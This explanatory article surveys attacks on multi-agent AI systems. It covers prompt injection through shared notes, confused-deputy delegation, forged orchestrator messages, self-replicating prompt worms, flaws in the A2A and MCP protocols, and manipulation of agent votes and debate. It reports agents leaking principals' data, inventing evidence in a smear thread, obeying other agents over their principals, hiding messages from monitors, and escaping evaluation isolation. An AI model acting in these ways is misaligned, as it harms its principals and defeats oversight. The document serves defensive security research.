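# Attacks on AI systems with many agents and parties: negotiation, hiring, diagnosis and the analysis of dependencies

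## What can an attacker exploit when AI agents depend on one another?

Companies and individuals now hand routine work to AI agents. An agent is a program that runs on a language model and takes actions towards a goal, such as sending messages, calling software tools or making payments. Agents often work in chains, where one supplies what another needs, such as a summary, a score, a note on file or a permission. An attacker who controls a single document, account or participant exploits these links to try to change a decision that another participant makes, perhaps in a price negotiation, a shortlist of job applicants or a medical diagnosis. Research on this problem is called multi-agent security, and the field took shape at a machine-learning workshop in 2023.

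Suppose a manufacturer's purchasing department runs two agents, one that reads incoming documents and one that has access to the company's mailbox. An unknown supplier sends a quotation as a PDF that contains a remark about how to deal with this supplier. The reading agent includes the remark in its summary, which it saves in a file of notes on suppliers. Two days later, an employee asks the mail agent to follow up on open quotations. The mail agent reads the notes, treats the remark as ordinary guidance and emails the supplier internal prices. The supplier gets them without having an account, writing to the mail agent or accessing the mailbox.

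The company is the principal of both agents, the party they act for. If the supplier has its own agent answering the mail, the supplier is a principal too, and the system is a multi-party deployment, one in which agents and people who may have different principals affect one another's decisions. A dependency is a link through which one participant's output, stored data or authority affects what another decides or does. The reading agent depends on the PDF, the mail agent depends on the notes, and the harm depends on the permission to send mail. The attack path is the chain from what the attacker controls to the harm. The attack surface is wider. It includes every point where anyone could influence the system, including points this supplier did not need, such as the software that stores the notes.

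The notes file is an example of shared state, which is memory, notes or files that one agent writes and another later reads. The mail agent uses the mailbox through delegated authority, which is permission to act that one participant passes to another. The notes lacked provenance, a record of where information came from and who has altered it. With such a record, an employee checking the mail agent's work could have seen that the remark came from the party that stood to gain from it.

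The supplier's technique is prompt injection, which means placing text in material a model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction or gives it undue weight. In direct injection, the attacker writes to the model directly, for instance in a chat window. In indirect injection, the text is in something the agent receives or fetches while working, like the PDF. The position paper *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) attributes the underlying weakness to the fact that a language model processes trusted instructions and untrusted data as one stream of tokens (the units of text it reads), with nothing at the source to separate them. A summary makes this worse because the supplier's remark reaches the mail agent in the reading agent's wording and from a file the company itself maintains, so a filter that looks for suspicious text from outside may miss it.

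The security company AppOmni demonstrated a similar chain in a commercial product, ServiceNow's Now Assist, whose agents can find and recruit one another. Its researcher Aaron Costello created a low-privileged user who could open support tickets but could not read other people's, and put the malicious text in one of that user's tickets. When an administrator set an agent to work on the ticket, a more powerful agent that manages records joined in, and the contents of a ticket the user had no right to see ended up in the user's own. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. The agents ran with the privileges of the administrator who started the task, not those of the user who wrote the ticket. They could recruit one another because, by default, the model supported it, agents on the same channel joined one team, and newly published agents were discoverable. The Hacker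 News (2025) quoted Costello as saying that this "isn't a bug in the AI", and ServiceNow confirmed that it intended the behaviour. AppOmni sells a monitoring tool for this problem, and Costello ran the test in his own configuration, so the test shows that the attack is possible but not how often anyone has used it.

An attacker can exploit a program that has more authority than he does by getting it to use that authority on his behalf. This is an old problem in computer security, known as the confused deputy. Six cyber security agencies from five countries warned of it in May 2026 in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. In their scenario, a procurement agent has broad access to finance, email and contracts, and other agents come to rely on its outputs. An attacker who compromises one minor tool in its workflow gains all of that access. He can change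 contracts and approve payments, and the audit logs look legitimate because every action ran under a trusted identity.

*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) reports the clearest early experiment, an attack on three open-source frameworks, AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT. In many such systems a coordinating agent, called the orchestrator, decides which agent to call next based on status reports from the others. The attacker puts a forged status message in a file or web page. An uncompromised agent that reads files or browses the web relays the message as though it were reporting its own progress, and the orchestrator then calls an agent that can run code. A malicious web page got these systems to run the attacker's code in 45 to 64% of attempts, averaged across the models tested in early 2025, and in every attempt for some pairings of model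 and orchestrator. In one AutoGen run, an agent refused to write the harmful program, but the file-reading agent then wrote one itself and a third agent executed it.

### Where the attacker stands and what the attack crosses

The most comprehensive review of these attacks so far is *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a September 2026 review of 197 works. The title abbreviates "systematisation of knowledge", a kind of review common in computer security. The review counts a system as multi-agent when it has at least two separately addressable participants whose outputs can affect one another, even if they all run on the same model. A planner and a critic that are only steps inside one agent do not qualify. Yang and colleagues call each separately addressable participant a "principal", a wider use of the word than the one above.

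Their threat model distinguishes four types of attacker by position. An external attacker controls only content or services outside the system, like the supplier with the PDF. A user-level attacker works through a legitimate interface, like the low-privileged ticket writer in the ServiceNow test. A member controls one or more of the participating agents. A supplier whose own negotiating agent takes part in a joint ordering system is already in this position without breaking into anything. An infrastructure attacker controls something that all participants share, such as the database that holds the notes or the coordinator that decides which agent receives which message.

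What an attacker can do depends on its powers as well as its position. Two members of the same system may differ in whether they can rewrite messages, vote, use tools or invite other members. A threat model has to state these powers, how long the attacker is present, and what property it protects and for whom. Most published experiments hold all of this constant during a run, but it may change in real deployments, where agents can create other agents, reroute messages and pass on permissions while they work. A claim that a system withstands a certain share of hostile members means little if the attacker can add members at will.

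From the starting position, the attacker's influence must cross one or more interfaces, the points where information, decisions or authority pass from one participant to another. Yang and colleagues identify six, and the purchasing department has an example of each.

| Interface | What happens there | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Admission | A user, agent, file or message enters the system | The mailbox accepts a PDF from an unknown supplier |
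| Message transfer | One participant's output reaches another | The reading agent reports a quotation as urgent, and the recipient cannot see that the supplier chose the word |
| State propagation | Stored information affects a later step | The mail agent acts on a note two days after the reading agent wrote it |
| Authority transfer and action | A participant passes on a permission or uses one | The mail agent sends internal prices from the company's own address |
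| Collective commitment | Separate outputs become one group decision | Three agents vote for the same supplier after reading the same planted review |
| Detection and intervention | A monitor observes, blocks, isolates or reverses something | A filter clears each message by itself and misses a pattern that only several messages together would reveal |

Message transfer and state propagation are similar, but a message takes effect when it arrives, while a stored note can bring back the attacker's influence long after the original exchange has ended. Timing also matters at the last interface, because a monitor that detects the leaked prices after the email has been sent can do little about them.

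In this scheme, an attack is a path from the attacker's position, through some interfaces, to a failure of the whole system. Yang and colleagues group the failures into seven families: influence that spreads beyond where it entered, loss of independence between participants, corrupted group decisions, diverted goals, leaks between participants, authority used beyond its original purpose, and loss of service. The purchasing case runs from an external attacker through admission, state propagation and action to a leak, and it also involves authority used beyond its purpose. Each step looks proper on its own, because the company is supposed to accept quotations, the reading agent to summarise them, and the mail agent to write to suppliers. Detecting the violation requires tracing the remark and the permission across the whole run.

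Triedman and colleagues had already formalized part of this idea. They describe a multi-agent system as a directed graph, MAS = (*A*, *C*), where *A* is the set of agents and *C* the set of connections between them. A run of the system is a list of actions in which the output of each action helps determine which agent acts next. A hijacking document is one that, once an agent has processed it, replaces the rest of the list with a sequence the attacker chose. This definition requires only that outputs steer the order of actions, not that any agent misbehave. Adaptive systems are useful because they let outputs do this.

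### What the interaction contributes

A multi-agent system can fail for reasons other than the interaction between its agents. The mail agent might have been just as likely to send the prices if it had opened the PDF itself. If so, the reading agent and the notes did not cause the failure, and the company would not fix the problem by securing them.

Yang and colleagues therefore distinguish four roles that interaction can play in a security result. An *inherited* effect already occurs with a single agent and stays largely the same when the link between agents is removed. An *amplified* effect can also occur with one agent, but interaction makes it more likely, longer-lasting, wider in reach or more damaging. For example, the supplier's remark might mislead one agent once, but in the notes file it can mislead every agent that opens the file until somebody deletes the remark.

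Other effects, which the review calls *composition-induced*, exist only in combination. For example, one purchasing agent might tell a supplier the total budget for an order, and another might tell it the number of units. Both agents follow their rules, but the supplier can divide the budget by the number of units to learn the highest price the company can pay per unit, which neither agent disclosed. Finally, an effect is *structurally multi-agent* when the protected property is a relation between participants. Examples are collusion and the manipulation of a quorum, the minimum number of votes a decision needs. A lone agent cannot collude, so there is no single-agent version of collusion to compare with.

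The boundaries between the four roles are not always sharp. In a 2024 experiment by Jones and colleagues, an attacker split a harmful coding task between Claude 3 Opus, a capable model that refused openly harmful requests, and a weaker Llama 2 70B whose safeguards the attacker had removed. The pair produced vulnerable code in 43% of attempts, against under 3% for either model alone. Strictly, this is a very large amplification unless neither model ever succeeded alone, though it is also natural to describe it as harm that the combination created.

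A high attack success rate (the share of attempts in which an attack achieves its stated aim) in a team of agents is weak evidence about how their interaction affects risk. A larger team gives an attack more chances to succeed. If a malicious document has a 5% chance of misleading each agent that reads it, and five agents read it independently, the chance that it misleads at least one of them is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. That is more than four times the chance for a single agent, although no agent has influenced another. Teams also tend to have more tools and broader permissions than a lone agent, and either difference could increase the harm even if the messages between agents played no part. Interaction can also reduce risk, since an agent summarizing a document for others may leave out the attacker's text. Yang and colleagues note that the same architecture may raise or lower risk depending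 on the models, the roles and the property at stake.

Delayed or persistent effects don't prove that agents interacted either. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses an attack on the ChatGPT app for macOS in which text from an untrusted document or website was saved to the app's long-term memory. The app then sent all of the user's later conversations to the attacker's server. This was state propagation in every practical sense, although the attack involved only one assistant.

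The experiment by Triedman and colleagues provides stronger evidence than most, but it is not conclusive. They report that forged status messages often got systems to execute malicious code, while previously known indirect injections almost never did so in the same systems. Because only the attacker's text changed, the comparison shows that the forged messages exploit something the older injections did not. The mechanism makes coordination between agents the likely explanation. Isolating the role of coordination would require a relation-removal test, which runs the same attack with and without a given link between agents. Most published evaluations don't include one.

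The right repair depends on how the leak arises. If the purchasing leak is inherited, the company can fix the mail agent or withdraw its permission to send prices. If the notes file amplifies the leak, the company can reduce it by recording where each note came from or by keeping text from unknown suppliers out of the file. If the leak comes from combining two disclosures that are each permitted, inspecting either agent alone will not find it.

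### From the 2025 agenda to the 2026 reviews

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) argues that such failures deserve their own field of study. Its central thesis is that security in these systems is non-compositional, meaning that agents that are safe individually can form an unsafe system. It attributes this to differences in what agents know, network effects that magnify small disturbances, goal-directed behaviour that appears only in the combined system, and shared state, which lets agents coordinate but also gives attackers a target. The paper defines the field as the study of threats that "emerge or are amplified" through interaction, the defences against them, and how those defences reduce performance and hinder coordination.

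The agenda is deliberately broad. It covers leaks, secret collusion, attacks by swarms of agents, cascading failures, attacks on overseers, and the manipulation of robots and of public opinion. It includes people and institutions in the system to be protected. It also allows for attackers who are not outsiders, because it distinguishes harm that a human operator intends from harm that arises from an agent's learned behaviour. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* discusses a later incident that illustrates this distinction, in which OpenAI's agents used shared infrastructure to get around their isolation during internal evaluations and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and at OpenAI itself.

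The agenda argues that monitoring may fail even when the monitor sees every message, because agents can in principle hide information in ordinary-looking text by methods that no statistical test can detect. The argument has solid theory behind it, but Schroeder de Witt and colleagues acknowledge that they take an "anticipatory posture", describing threats that the structure of these systems makes possible but that few people have yet observed in practice. The paper is therefore more useful for anticipating attacks than for learning which ones already happen.

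The 2026 reviews draw on more experiments and address narrower questions. Yang and colleagues differ from the agenda mainly in the evidence they require. The agenda's definition groups emergent and amplified threats together, whereas Yang and colleagues require experiments to show which of the two occurred and to rule out an inherited effect as the explanation. They are also stricter about security failures, counting lower accuracy or a drift in behaviour only if it violates a property stated in advance. A wrong answer from a diagnostic system is therefore not in itself evidence of a successful attack.

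*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) sorts 116 papers differently, by the part of the system under attack and by how long the attack takes to show. Its seven layers run from the underlying model through memory, tools and coordination between agents up to governance. Its four time classes run from a single model call to effects that build up across sessions or lie dormant in the model's weights. The purchasing case would fall under memory and the cross-session class. Only 6.3% of Chu's classifications fall where the three upper layers meet the two slowest time classes, although Chu rates the threats there as the most severe. A map of paths can hide this mismatch. One person did all the coding, so the exact percentage is less reliable than the pattern. The layers help a designer decide where to put a control, but they are less useful for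 an attack that enters as a document, persists as a memory and ends as an email, because it belongs to several layers at once.

Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026), in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, list 193 threats in nine categories and score 16 security frameworks against them. They found that no framework covers most of the threats in any category. They drafted the list with generative AI and had an expert review the output. The list is useful as a checklist, but a threat's inclusion is not evidence that the attack works.

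*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes treating the model as untrusted and enforcing rules at the boundary where an agent acts, so that a forbidden email is blocked regardless of who or what prompted it. In the purchasing department, a rule against sending internal prices to outsiders would have stopped the leak without any theory of how agents influence one another. Such rules help less with decisions in which no single action is forbidden. A negotiating agent may concede too much, a screening agent may rank the wrong applicant first, and a diagnostic agent may settle on the wrong disease, all without exceeding their permissions. In those cases the attacker only needs to influence a judgement that the agent is entitled to make.

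## How does an attack spread from one agent to another?

An attacker whose text reaches one agent can influence agents he has never contacted. He needs no access to the channels between them, as Chu notes of the early experiments, because the compromised agent passes the attack on in its ordinary messages. An agent may obey a message and forward it, write the attacker's text into shared state where another agent later reads it, or ask a second agent to do something only that agent has permission to do.

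A forwarded attack is a message that contains a harmful task, such as handing over data, and a request to pass the message on. An agent that treats incoming messages as work may carry out the task, look up a colleague in a directory and send it a copy. The colleague receives the message from an agent it already deals with, and the cycle repeats without further action by the attacker. If an agent does the task but ignores the request to forward the message, the attack spreads no further from that agent.

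An attack spreads more slowly through shared state, but the two agents never need to exchange a message. One agent saves the attacker's text and another loads it later, as happened with the supplier's remark in the purchasing department's notes. Han (2026) tested a simple form of this in *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer*. An agent running on DeepSeek-V4-Pro had refused a particular attack in all 20 attempts. Han then gave it the memory of an agent that had fallen for the same attack while running on a different model, Kimi-K2.7-Code, and the attack succeeded in 7 of 20 attempts.

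An attack can spread by borrowing authority, without copying itself. Suppose an attacker wants to read a calendar that only agent B can access on behalf of its principal. B would refuse a stranger but answers requests from agent A, so the attacker gives A a plausible reason to ask. A makes the request in its own name, B uses its own permissions to answer, and A passes the answer back to the attacker. This is the confused deputy problem again, with another agent between the attacker and the deputy.

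Each relay also removes evidence of where the request came from. A forwarded email usually includes the original sender's address, but an agent that summarises or rewrites a request may keep its substance and drop the sender's name, the quotation marks and any odd phrasing that would have raised suspicion. The next agent then receives a well-formed request from an agent it already works with. Each agent's log shows only that it received one message and sent another, so tracing the request to its source requires combining the logs.

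### Two attacks on Microsoft's internal platform

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (April 2026) describes tests of these attacks on a live internal platform with over 100 agents, each acting for a human principal. The agents ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-class models. A timer woke each agent every few minutes, so they acted without anyone prompting them. They could post in a public forum, message one another privately, schedule meetings, exchange currency and trade goods.

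By the time of the tests, the agents had been talking for weeks and had built up reputations, which the platform tracked through votes from other agents. Agents with low scores lost access to some tools. The platform also enforced a 30-minute gap between posts and capped tool use.

To start the worm, the researchers sent one agent a single message presented as a game. It asked the agent to disclose private data from its principal's wallet and to send the same instructions to another agent of its choice. All six agents in the test group disclosed data, picked a new target and forwarded the message. After six hops it returned to the first agent, and it went on circulating for over twelve minutes, until the agents reached their action limits. By then it had used more than 100 model calls, paid for by the victims' principals, which made the attack a denial of service as well as a data theft.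 The 30-minute gap between posts did not apply to the worm because it travelled by direct message.

In the proxy case, the attacker instead wanted sensitive information that one agent held about its principal, including a disability accommodation, a medical schedule, a preferred pharmacy and an emergency contact. He never wrote to that agent. He told an intermediary agent that its job was to help the first agent settle in and to report back on what it learned.

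The intermediary expanded this terse instruction into a questionnaire, introduced itself warmly and explained why it was asking. Over five messages the target agent disclosed the private information, and the intermediary relayed it to the attacker. After the first hop, nothing in the conversation pointed to him. The intermediary's principal didn't know that the agent was being used as a go-between. Microsoft observes that only someone tracing messages across the network could have seen the pattern, because no single agent had access to all the messages.

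These are case studies, and they show that the attacks can work on a realistic platform. They don't show how often. Microsoft gives no success rate for either attack and doesn't break the results down by model, and the worm ran in one group of six agents. (The researchers also staged a smear campaign and a false corroboration on the same platform, both of which concern group decisions.)

A leak in one agent doesn't always spread. In *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems*, Qiao, Cabilangan and colleagues (2026) put three agents and a simulated user into a group chat and gave one agent a secret. Injected prompts mostly failed to extract it. In the one case where the agent revealed the secret, the other two didn't repeat it. The test used Llama 3 8B, a small and old model, with only three to five runs per condition, so it is weak evidence about current systems. But it shows that one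 agent can reveal a secret without the others repeating it, so an experiment has to measure both.

### Self-spreading prompts from Morris II to AgentWorm

The idea of a self-copying prompt predates most of the agent platforms now in use. Morris II, a 2024 experiment named after the internet worm of 1988, demonstrated it in email assistants. The attacker planted the prompt in the store of messages from which an assistant retrieved background material, and the assistant then sent the prompt on in its own emails. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) points out that this gave the attacker no lasting control, because the spread stopped once the assistant no longer retrieved the poisoned message.

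Prompt Infection, also from 2024, applied the idea to systems of cooperating agents. It found that more capable models carried out the attack more effectively, according to *The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025). Chu's survey describes a similar result for agents that process images, in which one doctored image spread from agent to agent through a simulated population of about a million.

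*AgentWorm*, first circulated as ClawWorm, tested a worm on OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework with more than 40,000 active instances. An OpenClaw agent loads several text files at the start of every session, including one that contains its operating rules. The attack gets the agent to add the attacker's text to that file. From then on, the agent runs the attacker's command whenever it starts and includes the text in its replies in shared channels, where other agents read it.

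Zhang and colleagues ran 2,250 trials on five models. They counted a trial as a success only if the agent saved the text, ran the command after a restart and then passed the text on during a routine exchange. Overall, 63% of trials succeeded. The rate was 84% for MiniMax-M2.5, 78% for DeepSeek-V3.2, 56% for both GLM-5 and Nemotron-3-Super, and 40% for Kimi-K2.5.

The method of delivery mattered as much as the model. Attacks succeeded in 51% of trials when they used a link to a web page, 55% when they were written directly into the chat, and 82% when they were hidden in a "skill", an add-on that agents install from a public marketplace. Once the text was in the rules file, no agent removed it in 90 further trials with five restarts each.

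An agent can pass on an attack without running the harmful command itself, so an operator who looks only for harmful commands would miss some of the agents that spread it. Kimi-K2.5 saved the malicious text in 65% of trials and passed it on in 55%, but ran the command in only 48%, because it often blocked the command after the restart.

The experiment also measured how relaying affects an attack. Over chains of up to five hops, the worm travelled an average of 4.8 hops as a skill and 4.1 as a web link, since each new victim fetched the same file. When agents had to write out the text themselves, the average fell to 3.0. The wording became vaguer at each step, and a coordinator's order gradually turned into a peer's suggestion. On Microsoft's platform, by contrast, the intermediary's rewriting made the request more persuasive. Paraphrasing hides the source in both cases, but it tends to weaken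 an attack that depends on exact instructions and may strengthen one that needs only a believable question.

The researchers ran these tests on a private testbed, with the OpenClaw instances on one machine and simulated channels between them, and they scripted the first infection. The results are good evidence that unmodified OpenClaw could carry a worm in early 2026, but they don't show one spreading in the wild. Microsoft also cites *Agents of Chaos*, a live red-teaming exercise with several agents that covered how one agent influences another.

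### When does an attack grow?

Suppose each compromised agent contacts *k* others, and each of those complies with probability *p* and becomes a sender. Each compromised agent then produces *kp* new ones on average. Starting from a single agent, the expected number of new victims in round *n* is (*kp*)ⁿ. The attack grows if *kp* is greater than 1 and dies out if it is less than 1. Epidemiologists call this quantity the reproduction number.

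With *k* = 3 and *p* = 0.2, *kp* is 0.6. The expected numbers of victims in successive rounds are 1, 0.6, 0.36 and so on, which add up to 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5 agents, including the first, before the attack dies out. With *k* = 3 and *p* = 0.5, *kp* is 1.5. The expected numbers are then 1, 1.5, 2.25 and so on, and the tenth round after the first agent adds about 58 victims. These are averages, and even in this second case the attack has about a 24% chance of dying out, because the first few recipients may all refuse.

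Each agent that received Microsoft's worm forwarded the message to one other, so *k* was 1 and *kp* could reach the boundary of 1 but not exceed it, even if every agent complied. The worm moved through the group in a chain and then went round in a circle. If the message had asked each agent to write to three colleagues, *kp* would have exceeded 1 with just over a third of the agents complying.

Zhang and colleagues apply the formula to their own results, using the compliance rates they measured and assuming five contacts (*k* = 5). This gives 4.2 for MiniMax-M2.5 and 2.0 for Kimi-K2.5, so even the most resistant model they tested was at twice the threshold.

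An attack also spreads further the longer each agent stays compromised. In the simple formula, each agent sends the attack once, but an agent with a corrupted rules file sends it every day until somebody cleans the file. Zhang and colleagues assume that each infected agent contacts five peers per cycle and that operators clean 5% of infected agents per cycle, so an agent stays infected for 20 cycles on average. If agents stayed infected that long, the attack that died out above would spread. With three new contacts per cycle and a 20% compliance rate, each agent would infect about 12 others before anyone cleaned it.

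In a projection for 40,000 agents running Kimi-K2.5, the share infected levels off at about 95%. If operators cleaned half the infected agents in every cycle, that level would fall to 37%. These figures come from an equation with assumed contact rates, so reading them as forecasts would be a mistake.

Real networks break most of the formula's assumptions, which can slow an attack or help it spread. The formula assumes that every contact is new, but colleagues tend to have contacts in common, which slows an attack because it returns to agents it has already reached. Microsoft's worm was back at its starting point after six hops. The formula also assumes that all agents have the same number of contacts, but an orchestrator that exchanges messages with every other agent can keep an attack going in a network where the average agent would not.

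Compliance also varies by model and over time. In Zhang and colleagues' trials, repeated attempts raised the success rate on DeepSeek-V3.2 from 54% to 78%. On Microsoft's platform, compliance fell. One agent wrote a manifesto about privacy that became a top post, and other agents later echoed its language when they refused attacks that had worked before.

The most misleading assumption may be that agents decide independently. If a company runs 50 copies of one model with the same instructions, a message that fools one copy will probably fool most of the others. An average compliance rate of 20% might then mean that one message in five fools nearly every copy and the rest fool none. An attacker who can try several messages needs only one that works, so an average *kp* below 1 is weak evidence that such a company is safe.

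### Where the 82.4% figure comes from

In a July 2025 study, Lupinacci and colleagues tested 17 models, and 14 of them (82.4%) ran malware when another agent asked them to. The 82.4% figure circulates as a success rate for attacks that exploit trust between agents, but it is a share of models, not of attempts.

The researchers hid a malicious command in a document in a knowledge base. One agent answered questions from that knowledge base and could call on a second agent with access to a computer's command line. A model counted as vulnerable if the second agent ran the command and the attacker's machine received a connection. Of the 17 models tested, only Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 30B were not vulnerable. All 17 date from mid-2025 or earlier, and newer models have superseded them.

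Lupinacci and colleagues report that 7 of the 17 models ran the same command when it was given directly to a single agent, and 9 ran it when a single agent found it in a retrieved document. Six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Opus, refused both times but complied when another agent gave the command. The researchers conclude that models apply looser standards to other agents than to people or documents.

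That conclusion is plausible, but the tests changed the model's instructions as well as the source of the request. In the direct test, the researchers encouraged suspicion by asking the model to assess whether the text was malicious and to run it only if it seemed safe. In the peer test, they told the second agent that other agents would call on it to complete operations, which encouraged it to comply. Gemini 2.5 Flash also showed the opposite pattern, running the malware in both single-agent tests but refusing its peer's request. The study shows that a model that refuses in one setting may not refuse in another. It doesn't isolate trust in peers as the reason or measure how often a given attack on a given system would succeed.

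### Attacks through agent protocols

Early experiments on how attacks spread mostly used agents from a single framework, but agents from different companies increasingly communicate through shared standards. The two most relevant here are the Model Context Protocol (MCP) and the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A). MCP, which Anthropic released in 2024, connects an agent to tools and data. A2A, which Google introduced in 2025 and the Linux Foundation now governs, lets agents find one another and delegate tasks across organisations.

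Han's October 2026 study measured how often attacks over A2A succeed. The attacker held a valid credential for sending tasks and tried to get the receiving agent to install a small program. Once installed, the program took commands directly from the attacker, so the agent had only one chance to refuse. Han ran 900 attacks on three agent frameworks (Hermes, OpenClaw and Claude Code), each paired with five Chinese models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max. Of these attacks, 27% succeeded. In about half, the model refused outright or did only the harmless part of the task. In the rest, the model stopped partway or the agent's software blocked the attack.

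None of the three frameworks limited what a credential holder could ask for, so the rate would probably be lower in a system with finer permissions. But the attacker followed a fixed script, and a real attacker could succeed more often by adapting to the agent's replies.

Attacks succeeded 12% of the time on Hermes, 24% on OpenClaw and 45% on Claude Code. A note that Hermes places before each A2A message seems to explain part of the difference. It identifies the sender as a remote peer and warns the model not to follow instructions embedded in the message. Han replaced it with a note that still identified the remote peer but left out the warning, and the success rate rose from 0 to 60% in 20 runs with each note on one pairing of attack and model. OpenClaw's note records that a message arrived over A2A but gives no warning, and Han found that it had little effect. So telling the model where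 a message came from may not be enough unless the model is also told how to treat it.

A2A preserves little. In *A2ABreak*, Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026) analysed version 1.0.0 of the specification in September 2026, looking for attacks that remain possible when every participant follows the rules and turns on every optional safeguard. They used language models to turn the text into a formal map of the protocol's states and to search that map for gaps. They found 16 candidate flaws this way and kept 11 after reviewing them themselves. Two of the 11 closely match the routes described above.

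An attack can spread through shared state. The A2A protocol groups related tasks under a context identifier so that an agent can remember earlier exchanges. The specification ties each task to the client that created it but doesn't assign an owner to the context. A second client that knows the identifier can therefore add a task to another client's conversation and receive answers based on its history. The added text stays in that history and can distort the first client's later results. The attacker must first obtain the identifier, and an operator could check who owns the context, but the specification doesn't require this check.

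The other flaw lets one agent borrow another's authority. Under A2A, each agent knows the identity only of the agent that called it directly. Suppose a user delegates a task to agent A, which passes it to B, which passes it to C. If C needs a password or access token, its request travels back along the chain and appears to the user to come from A. The user can't tell who needs the credential or why. An attacker who controls B can keep the credential as it passes through and reuse it. In the purchasing department, an employee might think he was approving access for the company's own mail agent when the request had begun with a supplier's subcontractor.

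Lotfi and colleagues used machine-checked models to confirm both flaws and a third, and they are working with the protocol's maintainers to repair the first two. Their evidence covers what the protocol's rules permit, not how many deployed systems have added their own protections.

The third flaw helps an attacker join the chain. An A2A agent advertises its skills on an "agent card", and the protocol doesn't check that the claims are true. A digital signature on the card proves who published it, but not that the agent has those skills. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes rogue agents whose cards imitate the names and skills of legitimate ones.

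An agent can also attract tasks through the wording of its description alone. Qiao and colleagues had GPT-4o and Gemini Pro choose an agent for 106 flight-booking tasks. When two agents' cards had descriptions of similar length but different tone, the models chose the more positive one about 98% of the time. The test was small and used old models, but the method needed no hidden instruction or any text that a malicious-text filter would be likely to catch.

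MCP has a similar weakness in how it handles tool responses. An agent's host program sees a tool server's response but not how the server produced it. According to *TrustShiftProbe* (2026), the host adds this response to the model's context as trusted input by default. *MCPThreatHive* (2026) describes a 2025 vulnerability in the widely used GitHub MCP server, where researchers demonstrated that an attacker could extract other users' private data by placing instructions in a code repository's content.

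When a system uses both MCP and A2A, an attack can enter through one protocol and do its damage through the other. In *Protocol Pivoting*, Mohiuddin (2026) names this pattern and attributes it to the protocols' designers working independently, each assuming that their protocol would operate alone. For example, planted text might reach a research agent in a tool's response over MCP. The research agent then sends a request over A2A to a payments agent, which can authenticate the sender but has no sign that the tool was involved. A reviewer who checked each connection separately would find an agent reading data over MCP and a valid request from a known partner over A2A.

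## How can an attacker sway a group decision?

A purchasing department may not want to rely on one agent's opinion of a supplier, because any agent sometimes misreads a document or reasons badly. It can ask several agents and take a vote, let them debate until they agree, or have some of them check the others' work. Each arrangement helps only if the agents are unlikely to make the same mistake. An attacker can therefore sway the result by controlling some of the agents, corrupting something they all rely on, or persuading them during the discussion.

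### Five voters

Suppose five agents each judge whether a supplier's bid meets the specification, and each is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right whenever at least three of them are. The chance of exactly three, exactly four or all five being right adds up to

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.2048 + 0.4096 + 0.3277 = 0.942.

The vote is right 94.2% of the time, so it makes fewer than a third as many mistakes as a single agent.

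If the supplier controls two of the five agents and has them always vote for the wrong answer, the majority is right only when all three honest agents are right, which happens 0.8³ = 51.2% of the time. The department would do better to rely on one honest agent, which is right 80% of the time, and ignore the rest. Even one hostile voter removes nearly all the benefit of voting.

| What the attacker controls | How often the majority is right |
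|---|---|
| Nothing, and the five voters err independently | 94.2% |
| One voter | 81.9% |
| Two voters | 51.2% |
| Three voters | 0% |
| Nothing, but all five voters repeat one source that is right 80% of the time | 80% |
| The source that all five voters repeat | 0% |

No voter is hostile in the last two rows. If all five agents take their answer from the same credit report, the department counts one opinion five times, and a supplier who falsifies the report gets all five votes. If the agents copy the report on half of all bids and judge independently on the rest, the damage is smaller, and the majority is right about 87% of the time.

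Dependence also makes a result look more convincing. Five independent agents would all be right only about a third of the time, whereas five agents copying one report always agree. Someone who treats a unanimous vote as strong evidence will therefore be most confident when the agents have all copied one report, even though their five votes give no more information than one.

Agents can lose their independence in other ways than by sharing a document. Yang and colleagues note that agents may also share a model, a set of instructions or a search tool, and that compromised agents can coordinate through messages that look ordinary. They describe another study, *Lying with Truths*, in which individually true statements led a group to a false conclusion.

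Debate deliberately reduces agents' independence so that an agent with a good argument can correct the others, but agents often give in to bad arguments too. Aiello (2026), in *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*, tested seven open-weight models in October on three language-understanding tasks. Models often abandoned their original answer after a single exchange with a peer that disagreed. How much a model shifted depended more on its own susceptibility than on the peer's persuasiveness. Neither a model's size nor its consistency when working alone reliably predicted its behaviour, and a small model could overturn the judgement of a much larger one. An operator therefore can't assume that a strong model will resist a weak hostile one.

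A majority can also put pressure on an agent. Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, reports an experiment in which models did well on a simple visual test when working alone, but gave wrong answers when a majority favoured them. An attacker who can create the appearance of a majority may not need a good argument.

### A false accusation and a false audit

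Microsoft tried this on the internal platform where it had tested the worm. In one test, the attacker wanted to damage an agent's reputation without leaving a trace. He got a second agent to post a false warning on the public forum that the target was behaving suspiciously, then nudged a few other agents to upvote the post and back it up with made-up claims.

The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents. The agent that had posted the warning wrote 108 of them, prolonging a discussion that its principal had neither written nor approved. Other agents made up evidence, including a claim that the target had been probing for access permissions. One agent called the thread "a vibes-based witch hunt" and got more downvotes than upvotes. The attacker never posted, and nothing in the activity pointed to him.

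An agent that came across the thread late could easily mistake the 42 participants for 42 witnesses, though the whole discussion went back to one invented claim. Upvotes made the post more visible, which brought in more comments and more invented evidence. Microsoft doesn't report how many of the 42 joined without a nudge, or how many agents read the post and didn't join. The case shows how large a pile-on can become, but it is weak evidence of how easily the average agent joins one.

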